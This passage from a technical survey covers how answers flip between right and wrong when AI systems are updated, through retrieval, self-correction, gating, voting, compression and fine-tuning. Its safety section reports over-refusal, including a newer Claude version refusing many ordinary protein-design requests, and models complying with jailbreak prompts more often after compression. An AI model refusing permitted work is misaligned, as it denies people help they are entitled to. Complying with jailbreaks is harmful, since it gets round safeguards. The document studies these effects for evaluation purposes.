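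These harm rates probably overstate the harm in most real systems. The search covered only about 2% of Wikipedia, so it usually found nothing useful. The scoring also required an exact match, so an answer that named Canberra as the capital of Australia but added a detail counted as wrong. If documents make a model's answers longer, this rule counts some correct answers as harmful flips.

### When documents contradict what the model knows

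Retrieved documents can also be wrong. Fasolino edited retrieved passages to contain false statements, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. When one of the three passages was edited, the model lost 35.7% of the answers it had got right from the original passages. When all three were edited, it lost 72.0%. The model lost only 0.4% when the editing program found nothing to change, so the false statements caused nearly all of the losses.

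How readily a model abandons its own knowledge depends partly on its instructions. *RAG-Stress* (2026) took questions that models answered correctly from memory and changed one statement in a document to support a particular wrong answer. A strict instruction to follow the documents made the models adopt the wrong answer more often than a softer instruction did, by 14.0 points in one comparison and 9.7 in another. In *IRB* (2026), by contrast, models that knew the correct answer tended to keep it when the search returned the wrong material, and reasoning models made fewer errors here than other models.

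However, telling a model it can ignore the documents does not always prevent a drop in score. In Pandey's test, Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.5% without documents, 12.0% when told to rely on them, and 12.5% when told to use them only if they helped.

Tests that use only good documents can hide these differences between models. *RAGStress* (2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, gave five models 700 general-knowledge questions. Their scores differed by up to 44 points without documents, but by at most 1.4 points with accurate ones. False or contradictory documents lowered accuracy by 10 to 71 points, and several models scored lower than they had without documents. A model's score without documents did not predict how well it would withstand bad ones.

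*URAG* (2026) compared retrieval methods on two sets of questions: those the model had answered correctly without retrieval and those it had answered incorrectly. The methods that relied less on the retrieved documents preserved more correct answers but fixed fewer wrong ones.

### Flips that survive repeated calls

Most of these studies did not repeat their runs to measure noise. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) took more care in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, where they asked models to judge whether research ideas were novel, with and without the abstracts of five related papers. They called the model three times for each idea and took the majority verdict. Of the 308 ideas, GPT-5.4 judged 22 correctly without the abstracts but incorrectly with them. Its overall score still rose by 1.9 points with the abstracts, but the gain was not statistically significant.

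To find out why, Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten harmful flips in which all three calls were right without the abstracts and all three were wrong with them. Requiring unanimity screens out most flips that are due to chance. If a judge has an even chance of being right on each call, its majority verdict will go from right to wrong a quarter of the time by luck alone, but all three calls will go from right to wrong only once in 64 times.

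In some of the ten cases, the model had accepted an idea as a novel combination of known parts, but dismissed it as obvious after seeing separate papers about each part. Expert reviewers had praised the originality of these ideas. In other cases, the model had correctly recognised an idea as a mixture of familiar methods, but called it novel when none of the five abstracts described the whole idea. The prompt had also changed, so the model now had to judge novelty relative to the papers supplied. The reversals are therefore unlikely to be noise, but either the abstracts or the new wording could have caused them.

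## Can a system keep the helpful changes and reject the harmful ones?

A developer can use the old system for some cases and the new one for others. A gate is a rule for choosing which system's answer to use in each case, and the flip matrix shows the most that any gate could gain.

### What a perfect chooser would gain

Suppose a gate always picked a correct answer whenever either system had one. It would keep everything the old system got right and add every helpful flip. Counting from the other side, it would keep everything the new system got right and add back every harmful flip:

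perfect score = old accuracy + helpful flips = new accuracy + harmful flips

If the new system is the better default, a perfect chooser beats it by the share of harmful flips. In the invented test, a perfect chooser scores 73% for update A, one point above the new system's 72%, and 85% for update B, thirteen points above. A developer who can build a good gate could therefore gain far more from update B, even though it looked riskier.

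Real gates block some helpful flips and accept some harmful ones. A gate improves on the new system only if it blocks more harmful flips than helpful ones. With update B, a gate that accepts 90% of the helpful flips and half of the harmful ones would accept 135 helpful and 65 harmful flips. It would end with 770 correct answers, 50 more than the new system alone. With update A, the same gate would end with 722, only two more than the new system alone.

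Part of a perfect chooser's score comes from luck. The unchanged system described earlier scored 700 on each of two runs, but about 50 answers went from wrong to right between them and about 50 went from right to wrong. A perfect chooser between those runs would score about 750, even though the system was the same in both. A gate could capture some of that gain only by judging the answers themselves.

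### Why confidence in the old answer is not enough

The obvious gate keeps the old answer when the model is confident in it and replaces it otherwise. But confidence measures only whether the old answer is likely to be right. The value of a change also depends on what the change would do. If c is the chance that the old answer is correct, then

expected gain = (1 − c) × chance of fixing a wrong answer − c × chance of breaking a right one

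Two draft answers can each have a 60% chance of being correct, yet revising them after reading some documents can be expected to help one and harm the other. If the documents for the first draft are about the right subject, revision might fix a wrong answer 50% of the time and break a right one 5% of the time. The expected gain would be 0.20 − 0.03, or 17 correct answers per hundred such cases. If the documents for the second draft are about someone with a similar name, revision might fix a wrong answer 5% of the time and break a right one 40% of the time, for an expected loss of 22 correct answers per hundred. A gate based only on confidence in the draft would treat both cases the same way.

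### Gates for self-correction

In intrinsic self-correction, a model reconsiders its own answer without new information. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which this succeeded on general tasks using feedback from a prompted model. It also found that self-correction worked well when reliable outside feedback was available.

Zhang's study tested 29 open models on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), school mathematics (GSM8K) and questions about whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations (Corr2Cause). Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

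Llama-3.1-8B fixed 381 GSM8K answers and broke 44, for a net gain of 25.5 points. Llama-3.1-70B fixed 122 BoolQ answers and broke 159, so keeping all its first answers is better than accepting all its revisions. But keeping every first answer also gives up the 122 fixes, which would have added 3.7 points.

Some models may have repaired their GSM8K answers because the second pass gave them another chance to solve the problem, rather than because they corrected their first attempt. Qwen2.5-72B initially scored only 40.9% on GSM8K, while a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters scored 79.5%. The models did not all have the same prompts and length limits, and these differences probably explain some of the low first scores.

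The wording of the request also mattered. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for reconsidering the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, and the instructions that pushed hardest for a change added more harmful flips than helpful ones.

Zhang then trained small classifiers, called gates, to decide whether a model should revise its first answer. The training examples were labelled by whether revision helped or harmed. Each gate uses only features of the first answer, such as its length, the probabilities the model gave its words, and whether it followed the required format. Because the gate runs before the model revises, it also saves computation, unlike the CASE rule for tool use.

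On BoolQ, the gates beat both simple policies, always keeping and always revising, for 19 of the 25 models with gate results. They beat both policies for only 5 of 28 models on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause, and four of the five GSM8K wins were by a single question.

For five combinations of model and test, Zhang reports both the total flips and the flips that the gate accepted.

| Model and test | Helpful flips accepted | Harmful flips accepted | Compared with always revising |
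|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 369 of 381 | 24 of 44 | +0.6 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 81 of 96 | 17 of 40 | +0.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 191 of 213 | 30 of 49 | −0.1 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B, GSM8K | 127 of 130 | 43 of 44 | −0.2 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B, Corr2Cause | 138 of 301 | 33 of 50 | −6.5 |

The gate for Llama-3.1-8B blocked 20 harmful flips and 12 helpful ones, a net gain of eight answers where a perfect gate would have gained 44. Almost all of the model's improvement came from revising rather than from the gate. The last gate in the table accepted 66% of the harmful flips but only 46% of the helpful ones, which is worse than choosing at random.

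Gate results differed most between two Qwen models. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% with its revisions, and 86.0% with the gate. On Corr2Cause, revision raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate it stayed at 56.1%.

Zhang calls the gate results exploratory, with good reason. Many of them come from saved summaries that Zhang could not match to a particular training run. Some of the older training scripts chose the gate's threshold on the data supplied for validation. If the reported scores come from the same data, they overstate how well the gate works. The two sets of counts in the table are consistent with the published scores, but Zhang could not confirm that they cover the same questions. The 5.2-point win for Qwen2.5-7B therefore needs to be replicated on new questions before anyone relies on it.

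A developer can also use earlier data to choose one policy (keeping, revising or gating) for each model and task. In Zhang's records, 10 of the 82 combinations still scored lower with this approach than with the first answers.

### Revising a draft with retrieved evidence

*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about gates. The researchers trained their gates on about 135,000 questions, set the thresholds on another 15,000 and tested the gates on a separate 25,870. Llama-3.1-8B first answered each question without retrieval, then revised its draft using five Wikipedia passages found by a search system. The researchers compared a neural retriever (DPR), keyword search (BM25), and BM25 with a second model reordering its results.

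Their gate is a fine-tuned copy of the same Llama model. It takes the question, the draft and the passages as input, and estimates the chances that revision would repair the answer, harm it or leave its correctness unchanged. The system revises the draft if the chance of repair exceeds the chance of harm by more than a set threshold. The table shows averages over three training runs of the gate.

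| | DPR | BM25 | BM25, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful flips, share of all questions | 9.3% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Harmful flips, share of all questions | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Score, always keep the draft | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Score, always revise | 53.7% | 54.6% | 57.8% |
| Score, learned gate | 54.9% | 56.0% | 58.8% |
| Score, perfect chooser | 56.7% | 58.0% | 60.8% |
| Helpful flips the gate accepted | 96.0% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
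| Harmful flips the gate accepted | 46.4% | 43.0% | 38.0% |

The gate gained 1.1 to 1.3 points more than always revising, which is 36% to 41% of what a perfect chooser would have gained. It lost few repairs but still let through 38% to 46% of the harmful flips. An automated judge scored the answers. A human annotator labelled a sample of 470 pairs and found almost the same share of harmful flips (5.7%, against the judge's 5.5%).

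Reordering the search results repaired more wrong answers but did not reduce the harm to correct ones. Even a good passage can cause a mistake. When asked to name Henry VIII's second wife, the model correctly answered Anne Boleyn. The top passage confirmed this but also mentioned a later wife, and the model changed its answer to Anne of Cleves.

With DPR, revision fixed 17.7% of the wrong drafts and broke 6.4% of the right ones. If those two rates applied equally to every draft, a gate would need to predict only whether the draft was right, not how revision would affect it, and the system should revise any draft with less than about a 73% chance of being right. One of the two confidence-based gates that Kashani Motlagh and colleagues tested asked the model whether its own draft was true and used the probability it gave to "true". That gate revised at least 85% of the drafts and gained less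 than 0.1 points over always revising.

The other was a fine-tuned model like the main gate, but trained to predict whether the draft was correct. It gained 0.6 to 1.1 points, roughly half to four-fifths of the main gate's gain. Predicting the effect of revision instead added 0.7 points with DPR, a difference that was clear across training runs, and 0.2 and 0.3 points with the other two searches, where the difference was not clear. A well-trained confidence estimate is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the model's own assessment of its draft is almost useless here.

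### When a fresh answer is the better alternative

Besides having the model revise its draft, Kashani Motlagh and colleagues had it answer from the same passages without seeing the draft. They trained a gate to choose between the draft and this fresh answer.

| | DPR | BM25 | BM25, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the fresh answer | 49.1% | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Learned choice, draft or revision | 54.9% | 56.0% | 58.8% |
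| Perfect choice, draft or revision | 56.7% | 58.0% | 60.8% |
| Learned choice, draft or fresh answer | 57.1% | 58.3% | 61.1% |

Fresh answers were less accurate than revisions, but they were more useful as alternatives to the draft. An imperfect gate that could select fresh answers scored higher than a perfect gate that could select only drafts or revisions.

The flip matrix shows how this can happen. A perfect gate's score is the old accuracy plus the helpful flips, so harmful flips do not lower it. With DPR, the learned gate scored 57.1%, compared with 47.4% for the drafts, so the fresh answers must have corrected wrong drafts on at least 9.7% of the questions. The fresh answers alone scored 1.7 points above the drafts, so they must also have replaced correct drafts with wrong answers on at least 8.0% of the questions, more than twice the share for revision. Fresh answers are therefore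 the better choice when a good gate is available, although revision is better without one.

The difference was larger for OLMo 3 7B, another open model: choosing between drafts and fresh answers scored 4.0 to 4.6 points higher than choosing between drafts and revisions. Letting the gate choose among all three answers did not significantly improve either model. For Llama with DPR, the revision was the only correct answer on 181 of the 25,870 questions, and the gate introduced more mistakes by choosing revisions than it corrected.

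A revision may add little because it stays close to the draft. The model was prompted to keep the draft unless the evidence clearly supported a different answer, and it often returned the draft unchanged. Ning, Li and Yu (2026) examined what a draft contributes when a second, stronger model reviews it in *Revision or Re-Solving?*. On 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 33.3%. Gemini Flash raised the score to 87.4% when it reviewed those answers, but it scored 89.9% when it answered the questions without seeing them.

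Drafts had a larger effect on programming problems. Reviewers did better with an empty program template than with the weaker model's code, probably because they tried to repair a flawed program when they should have started over. When Ning and colleagues swapped the roles, the stronger model's drafts generally helped the weaker reviewer. Developers who plan to have one model revise another's work should therefore also test the reviewer on its own.

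### Voting over several revised answers

A system can also reduce harmful flips without predicting them, by revising several attempts at the same question and taking the most common answer. Suppose five attempts all start correct, and each has an independent 20% chance of becoming wrong when revised. The correct answer loses its majority only if at least three become wrong, which happens 5.8% of the time.

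Voting suppresses isolated helpful flips in the same way. If all five attempts start out wrong and revision has a 30% chance of fixing each one, the correct answer wins a majority only 16.3% of the time, though it can still get the most votes without a majority if the wrong answers differ from one another.

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to mathematics problems. The model makes eight attempts at each problem and criticises and corrects each one over four rounds, and then a vote decides the final answer. For some models and rounds, correction broke more individual answers than it fixed, yet the vote usually scored higher than a vote over eight unrevised attempts. On one geometry problem, one attempt had the right answer, 28 degrees, in the second and third rounds, but the model changed it to 112 in the fourth. The final answer was still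 correct because five of the other attempts ended at 28.

The comparison was uneven, because each revised attempt needed twelve more generations than an unrevised one. With equal computing, the advantage disappeared. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, used a kind of revision that needs less computing and gave plain voting the same total amount. The two methods tied on three of five mathematics tests, and plain voting won the other two by up to 7.3 points because it could use about six times as many votes. On a set of competition problems, though, the method with revision was faster at the same accuracy, taking a median of 78.5 seconds per question compared with 176.5 for plain voting.

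Choosing among several versions matters most when the reviser often makes correct answers wrong. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes a revision model trained on examples in which every earlier answer was wrong. When given correct answers, the model changed about 38% of them to wrong ones. The researchers therefore used a vote or a separate scoring model to choose from the whole sequence of answers instead of taking the last one.

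Voting fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), each question had 32 sampled answers, some right and some wrong. When most were right, the vote picked a correct answer at least 99% of the time on both an arithmetic puzzle and school mathematics. When correct answers were in the minority, it did so only 39% of the time on the puzzle and 19% on school mathematics. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model had to check altered mathematical solutions. Voting lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score on one of the questions from 76.3% to 32.0%, because it reinforced a wrong judgement that the model made most of the time.

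### How predictable is harm?

Harm is easiest to avoid when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reconsider their answers to several kinds of problem. In one, the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The others included a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBEH) and expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam), both multiple-choice. The table gives helpful and harmful flips as percentages of all items.

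| Model | Logical formulas | BBEH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (two versions) | 3.0 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

On the formulas, the models fixed many answers and broke almost none. A simple program could prevent those few errors by accepting only revisions that satisfy the formula. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini Pro gained only 1.2 points while a fifth of its answers flipped. The other four models initially scored between 9.5% and 16.5%, so many of their flips may be one guess replacing another, which no system could predict. Stav and colleagues did not run a repeat-run baseline to show how many.

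Harmful flips were also rare in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). A small model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, but a larger reasoning model chose the next word fragment wherever their predictions differed strongly. Of 400 problems, 152 went from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong. The net gain of 149 matches the rise in problems solved at least once in eight attempts. If the flips were counted this way, the count misses some of the harm, because a problem still counts as solved when seven of its eight attempts fail.

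For factual questions, the retrieved passages contain much of the information about whether a revision will do harm. When Kashani Motlagh and colleagues retrained their gate with passages retrieved for a different question, its gain over always revising fell from 1.1–1.3 points to about 0.2. With DPR, revision made 16.5% of the correct drafts incorrect when none of the passages contained an accepted answer, compared with 2.7% when at least three did.

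A working gate cannot use that rule because it does not have the answer key. It has to judge whether the passages answer the user's question, which is close to the task the revising model has just failed. When the question was who wrote the screenplay for *The Terminal*, the draft was correct, but the search returned passages about *The Terminator*, and the model replaced the right name with one of that film's writers. In just over half of the harmful flips on questions about lesser-known subjects, the new answer likewise came from passages that had no title matching the subject and contained no accepted answer.

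These results suggest that harm is partly predictable. The gates in this study blocked about half of the harmful flips, or slightly more, while losing 4% to 6% of the helpful ones. In a single training run, they also worked on a question set that was not in their training data. Their performance varied by model.

| Model that drafts and revises | Harmful flips, share of all questions | Gate's gain over always revising | Share of the possible gain |
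|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.1–4.5% | 1.2–2.7 points | 40–62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1–3.3% | 1.1–1.3 points | 36–41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2–1.6% | 0.1–0.2 points | 10–12% |

GPT-OSS-20B broke the fewest answers, and its gate also recovered the smallest share of the possible gain. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the careless mistakes of a weak reviser may be easier to spot than the rarer mistakes of a better one. No one has yet run this test on a leading commercial model. A developer can find the possible gain by counting harmful flips before training any gate. For a model like GPT-OSS-20B, even a perfect gate could add less than two points.

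## What do flips look like in safety evaluations?

Safety evaluations score how a model behaves, for example whether it refuses to help with a crime. The flip matrix still works when the two outcomes are safe and unsafe behaviour, but refusing is only right for some requests. A model that refused everything would never help with a crime, but it would also be useless for legitimate requests. Developers therefore need one matrix for harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and another for benign requests, which it should answer. Researchers call refusing benign requests over-refusal.

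In the matrix for harmful requests, a flip is harmful when the new model answers a request that the old model refused, and in the matrix for benign requests, when the new model refuses a request that the old model answered.

Suppose a test has 500 requests of each kind, and the old model handles 450 of each correctly, for a score of 90%. Here are two possible updates.

| | More cautious update | More permissive update |
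|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests newly refused | 35 | 10 |
| Harmful requests newly answered | 5 | 40 |
| Benign requests newly answered | 10 | 35 |
| Benign requests newly refused | 40 | 5 |
| Overall score | 90% | 90% |

The cautious update reduces the number of harmful requests answered from 50 to 20 but raises the number of benign requests refused from 50 to 80. The permissive update does the reverse, and the overall score is the same for both. Separate scores for harmful and benign requests would show this difference, but they would not show that the cautious update answers five harmful requests that the old model refused.

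### Benign requests that a new version refuses

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 protein-design requests to three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, five times each. A third of the requests involved ordinary human proteins, a third proteins from dangerous pathogens, and a third toxins or the most tightly controlled pathogens.

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the majority outcome changed on 23 requests, always from answered to refused. Of these, 21 were about ordinary human proteins. Both versions refused every request in the most dangerous group. The refusal rate for benign requests rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, which on its own could be mistaken for a safety improvement. Noise is unlikely to explain the changes, because no majority outcome changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

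The change may not have come from the model. Almost all the Claude refusals (99.8%) received the same reason label, which would fit a filter that Anthropic runs alongside the model. Users lose the answer either way, but the comparison can't show what safety training does to benign requests. Measuring that would require testing one model just before and just after its safety training and reporting both matrices. Few such counts have been published.

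### Compression and faster serving

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with compressed 4-bit copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's safeguards, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% before compression and 34.8% after. The compressed copy refused 54 prompts that the original had complied with, and complied with 13 that the original had refused.

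The compressed copy looks safer, but it also refused about 15% of 210 benign requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%. It refused plainly worded safe requests about as often as before. Compression therefore seems to have made the model more likely to refuse requests written in that style, without making it better at recognising harm. In a separate test designed to weaken refusals, Qwen2.5-3B became less safe. Of its replies to 562 harmful requests, 68 changed from safe to harmful and 33 changed from harmful to safe.

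As a baseline, Kaya used 8-bit copies, which are almost identical to the originals. In the same test, their outcomes changed on 3% to 10% of the requests, but the overall rate did not change significantly. When Kaya replaced the 4-bit rounding errors with random errors of the same size, the average effect was close to zero. The shifts therefore depended on the particular rounding errors, so a safety result for one compressed copy may not hold for another copy of the same model.

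General quality checks can miss such changes. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) covers 51 combinations of model and compression format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The paper reports refusal rates, not flips, but a fall of 68 points means that at least 68% of the requests went from refused to answered.

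Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, counted flips for a different shortcut, using fewer experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model sends each word fragment through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, so using fewer can make it faster. The researchers gave seven models 472 harmful requests inside a known jailbreak prompt, first with the usual number of experts and then with about two-thirds as many. They also repeated the run with the usual number.

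| Model | Harmful replies, usual experts | Harmful replies, fewer experts | Flips when rerun unchanged (to harmful / to safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 46.6% | 65.0% | 9 / 11 |
| OLMoE | 24.2% | 33.7% | 9 / 12 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.6% | 50.2% | 17 / 19 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 41.7% | 42.5% | 14 / 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.6% | 6.0% | 12 / 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10.0% | 5.8% | 5 / 3 |
| Moonlight-16B | 86.9% | 81.6% | 3 / 5 |

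With fewer experts, 101 of Qwen1.5-MoE's replies went from safe to harmful, and the published rates imply that 14 went the other way. A rerun would produce about 14 such changes, far fewer than 101. The model also refused fewer safe requests (18.8%, down from 24.0%), so it had become more willing to answer in general. No tested model's score on a general-knowledge exam fell by more than 1.8 points.

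Most of the damage arose while the models read the prompt and began their replies. When Potraghloo and colleagues used all the usual experts for that stage and fewer afterwards, the three models that had become less safe were within 1.3 points of their original rates.

### Adding documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave many more unsafe replies with the passages. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

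Here the two rates limit harmful flips to between 8.9% and 9.2% of the questions, or about 500. For Zephyr, a model whose unsafe rate stayed near 39%, the rates are consistent with harmful flips on anywhere from almost none to more than a third of the questions. An and colleagues chart the overlap between unsafe questions and find that many stay unsafe while others become unsafe.

Harmful passages explain only part of the increase. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies to 7.9% of the questions even when automated checks found nothing unsafe in the passages. In some of these cases, the models used harmless information in harmful ways, and in others they added harmful details learned in training.

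Gemma-7B seemed unaffected by the passages, mainly because it was bad at using them. It refused 22.2% of 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, while no other model refused more than 4.7%. In a safety score based only on harmful questions, this weakness would have counted in its favor.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models 346 harmful questions, controlled which documents the models received, and checked how often each model gave the harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 6.4% of the questions without documents and 41.3% when one of the documents contained the answer, so at least 120 questions flipped to a harmful answer. With documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, the rate was 4.3%, and with random documents it was 0.3%.

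The low rate with random documents is weak evidence of safety. Models often declined because the documents lacked the information, and they may answer once a search finds it. The "safe both times" cell of the matrix would be more informative if it separated these refusals from refusals on safety grounds.

The two studies differ on whether safe documents cause harm. When documents were on topic but lacked the answer, Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear rise in unsafe replies only for Qwen-2.5-7B. They used different models and chose the documents themselves, which may explain the difference.

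Documents can also increase over-refusal. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama-3-8B refused more benign questions as the share of harmful documents in its prompt grew, while benign documents made little difference. Retrieval can therefore make the same model worse on both matrices, but these studies measured the two effects separately. Testing one retrieval system with both matrices would show whether the effects occur together.

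### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Training a model on ordinary, harmless examples can also weaken its refusals. Based on the model's internal activity, *DataShield* (2026) attributes this to a greater inclination to comply with both harmful and benign requests, even though the model could still tell them apart.

The size of fine-tuning's effect on safety is uncertain. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety results varied surprisingly even with trivial changes to the training set-up. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning changed with the choice of test and grader. A flip matrix for one fine-tuned model would therefore need a baseline from a second training run as well as one from repeated answers.

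Paired counts are scarcer for fine-tuning than for compression. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) compares fine-tuned models request by request, but its paired measure takes only the requests that both models refuse when asked directly and counts how many each model answers under pressure. This isolates the effect of pressure but leaves out requests that either model answers without pressure, which also belong in the matrix.

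### Declining to answer without losing correct answers

A model should also decline when a question has no valid answer. Like safety training, training it to do this may make it decline questions that it used to answer correctly. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, set a limit on these losses in advance and then caught as many unanswerable questions as the limit allowed.

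Zhang worked with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. Zhang's method, ReFrain, trains a small classifier to estimate, from the scores the model gives to possible first words of its reply, whether a question is answerable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, ReFrain replaces the answer with "none of the above". Zhang set the threshold on 2,406 separate answerable questions, choosing the highest value that kept the number of lost correct answers within the limit. The table shows the results on 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions.

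| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.6% | – | – |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed when setting the threshold | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, losses of up to 0.5% allowed | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA (an existing training method) | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Ordinary training on unanswerable examples | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |
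| ReFrain's classifier at its default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |

EmbLoRA lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 points, because the 41 wrong answers it corrected offset most of the 62 right answers it made wrong. ReFrain never fixes a wrong answer, because it can only replace an answer with "none of the above".

Ordinary training on unanswerable examples disproportionately affected what the model had learned most recently. The model lost 34 of the 57 answers (60%) that an earlier round of training had corrected, but only about 2% of its other correct answers.

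Zhang then tested new images without further changes, using 912 answerable and 816 unanswerable questions. ReFrain lost no correct answers at either setting. Ordinary training lost four correct answers and fixed five wrong ones. It also declined 4.9 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than ReFrain's looser setting, so it was arguably the better choice on this test. ReFrain's advantage is that a developer can choose the limit on losses, though a limit set on one collection of questions may not hold on another.

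### Why a few flips matter and are hard to measure

Well-trained models seldom give unsafe replies to direct requests, so a few flips can represent a large relative change. Suppose that after an update, a model answers six of 1,000 harmful requests it used to refuse and refuses one it used to answer, raising the number of unsafe replies from 5 to 10. That half-point change would hardly matter in a test of general knowledge, but here it doubles the unsafe rate. Yet even if the update had no real effect, seven flips would split at least this unevenly one time in eight. In the experiment by Potraghloo and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B gave about 31 harmful replies, and rerunning it unchanged added a net eight, about a quarter more.

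Even if none of n independent requests gets an unsafe reply, the true rate of unsafe replies could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. In one diagnostic step, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), a study of compressing a model's working memory, found no flips among 20 prompts for two models and expanded the set to 50. Zero flips in 20 would be compatible with a true rate as high as roughly 15%.

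Repeating the same requests does not solve this. In a separate test of clearly harmful requests, Opus 4.7 refused in all 75 trials, which were 15 requests run five times each. Weidener and colleagues give a 95% interval of 95.1% to 100% for the refusal rate, but the same formula gives a lower limit of about 80% if the sample is the 15 requests.

Repeats are still necessary to find requests that are only sometimes unsafe. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found that the verdict from one Llama 3.1 8B reply at a temperature of 1.0 matched the verdict from many replies on only 90.3% of prompts. If a request has a 5% chance of an unsafe reply, a single trial misses it 95% of the time and ten trials miss it 60% of the time. A majority vote would almost always label it safe. For severe harms, it makes more sense to count a request as unsafe if any reply is unsafe, using the same number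 of trials for both versions.

Automatic graders can undercount or overcount harmful replies. For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya's grader labeled 21.1% of replies harmful, while Kaya labeled 38.3% harmful by hand. The gap arose partly because many replies were cut off just as the model began to comply. Potraghloo and colleagues' grader overcounted, showing an 18.4-point rise in harmful replies for Qwen1.5-MoE, compared with 13.6 points when human annotators counted only clearly harmful replies.

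Graders also miss different kinds of harm. In the tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, one grader flagged 0.2% of replies about fraud and another flagged 16.2%, but the first flagged more replies about chemical weapons. When harm is rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the grader is accurate. If 3 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and the grader catches all 3 but wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, about 10 of its 13 flags will be wrong.

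As with faulty answer keys, people need to check a sample of the unflipped cases as well as the flips. Kaya reviewed all 101 pairs of Qwen2.5-3B replies on which the grader's verdict had changed, and 50 of the 461 pairs on which it had not. The review raised the estimated increase in harmful replies from 6.2 points to 19.4. The 95% interval was wide, from 6.0 to 33.4 points, because those 50 pairs had to represent all 461.

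## How should harmful flips count in a decision to deploy?

A harmful flip and an old error that an update fails to fix each add one wrong answer to a system's total. If the two are equally bad, a developer can ignore the flip matrix and deploy the version with the higher score.

### The case for the net score

Suppose every wrong answer costs a company one dollar. In the invented test, the old system's errors cost $300 per 1,000 questions, and the errors from either update, A or B, cost $280. B breaks 120 more answers than A, but it also fixes 120 more, so the company saves $20 with either.

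This argument still works when some questions matter more than others. If a wrong drug dose does 50 times as much harm as a wrong film date, the developer can give dosage questions 50 times the weight. Each version's weighted score depends only on its own answers, so the developer doesn't need to compare the two versions item by item.

The flip matrix can therefore change the decision only if an error on a case the old version got right is worse than an error on a case it also got wrong.

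### A price for harmful flips

The harm weight, λ, is the number of helpful flips needed to make up for one harmful flip. The rule is to deploy the update if the helpful flips exceed λ times the harmful flips. The value of an update, counted in helpful flips, is

helpful − λ × harmful = net change − (λ − 1) × harmful

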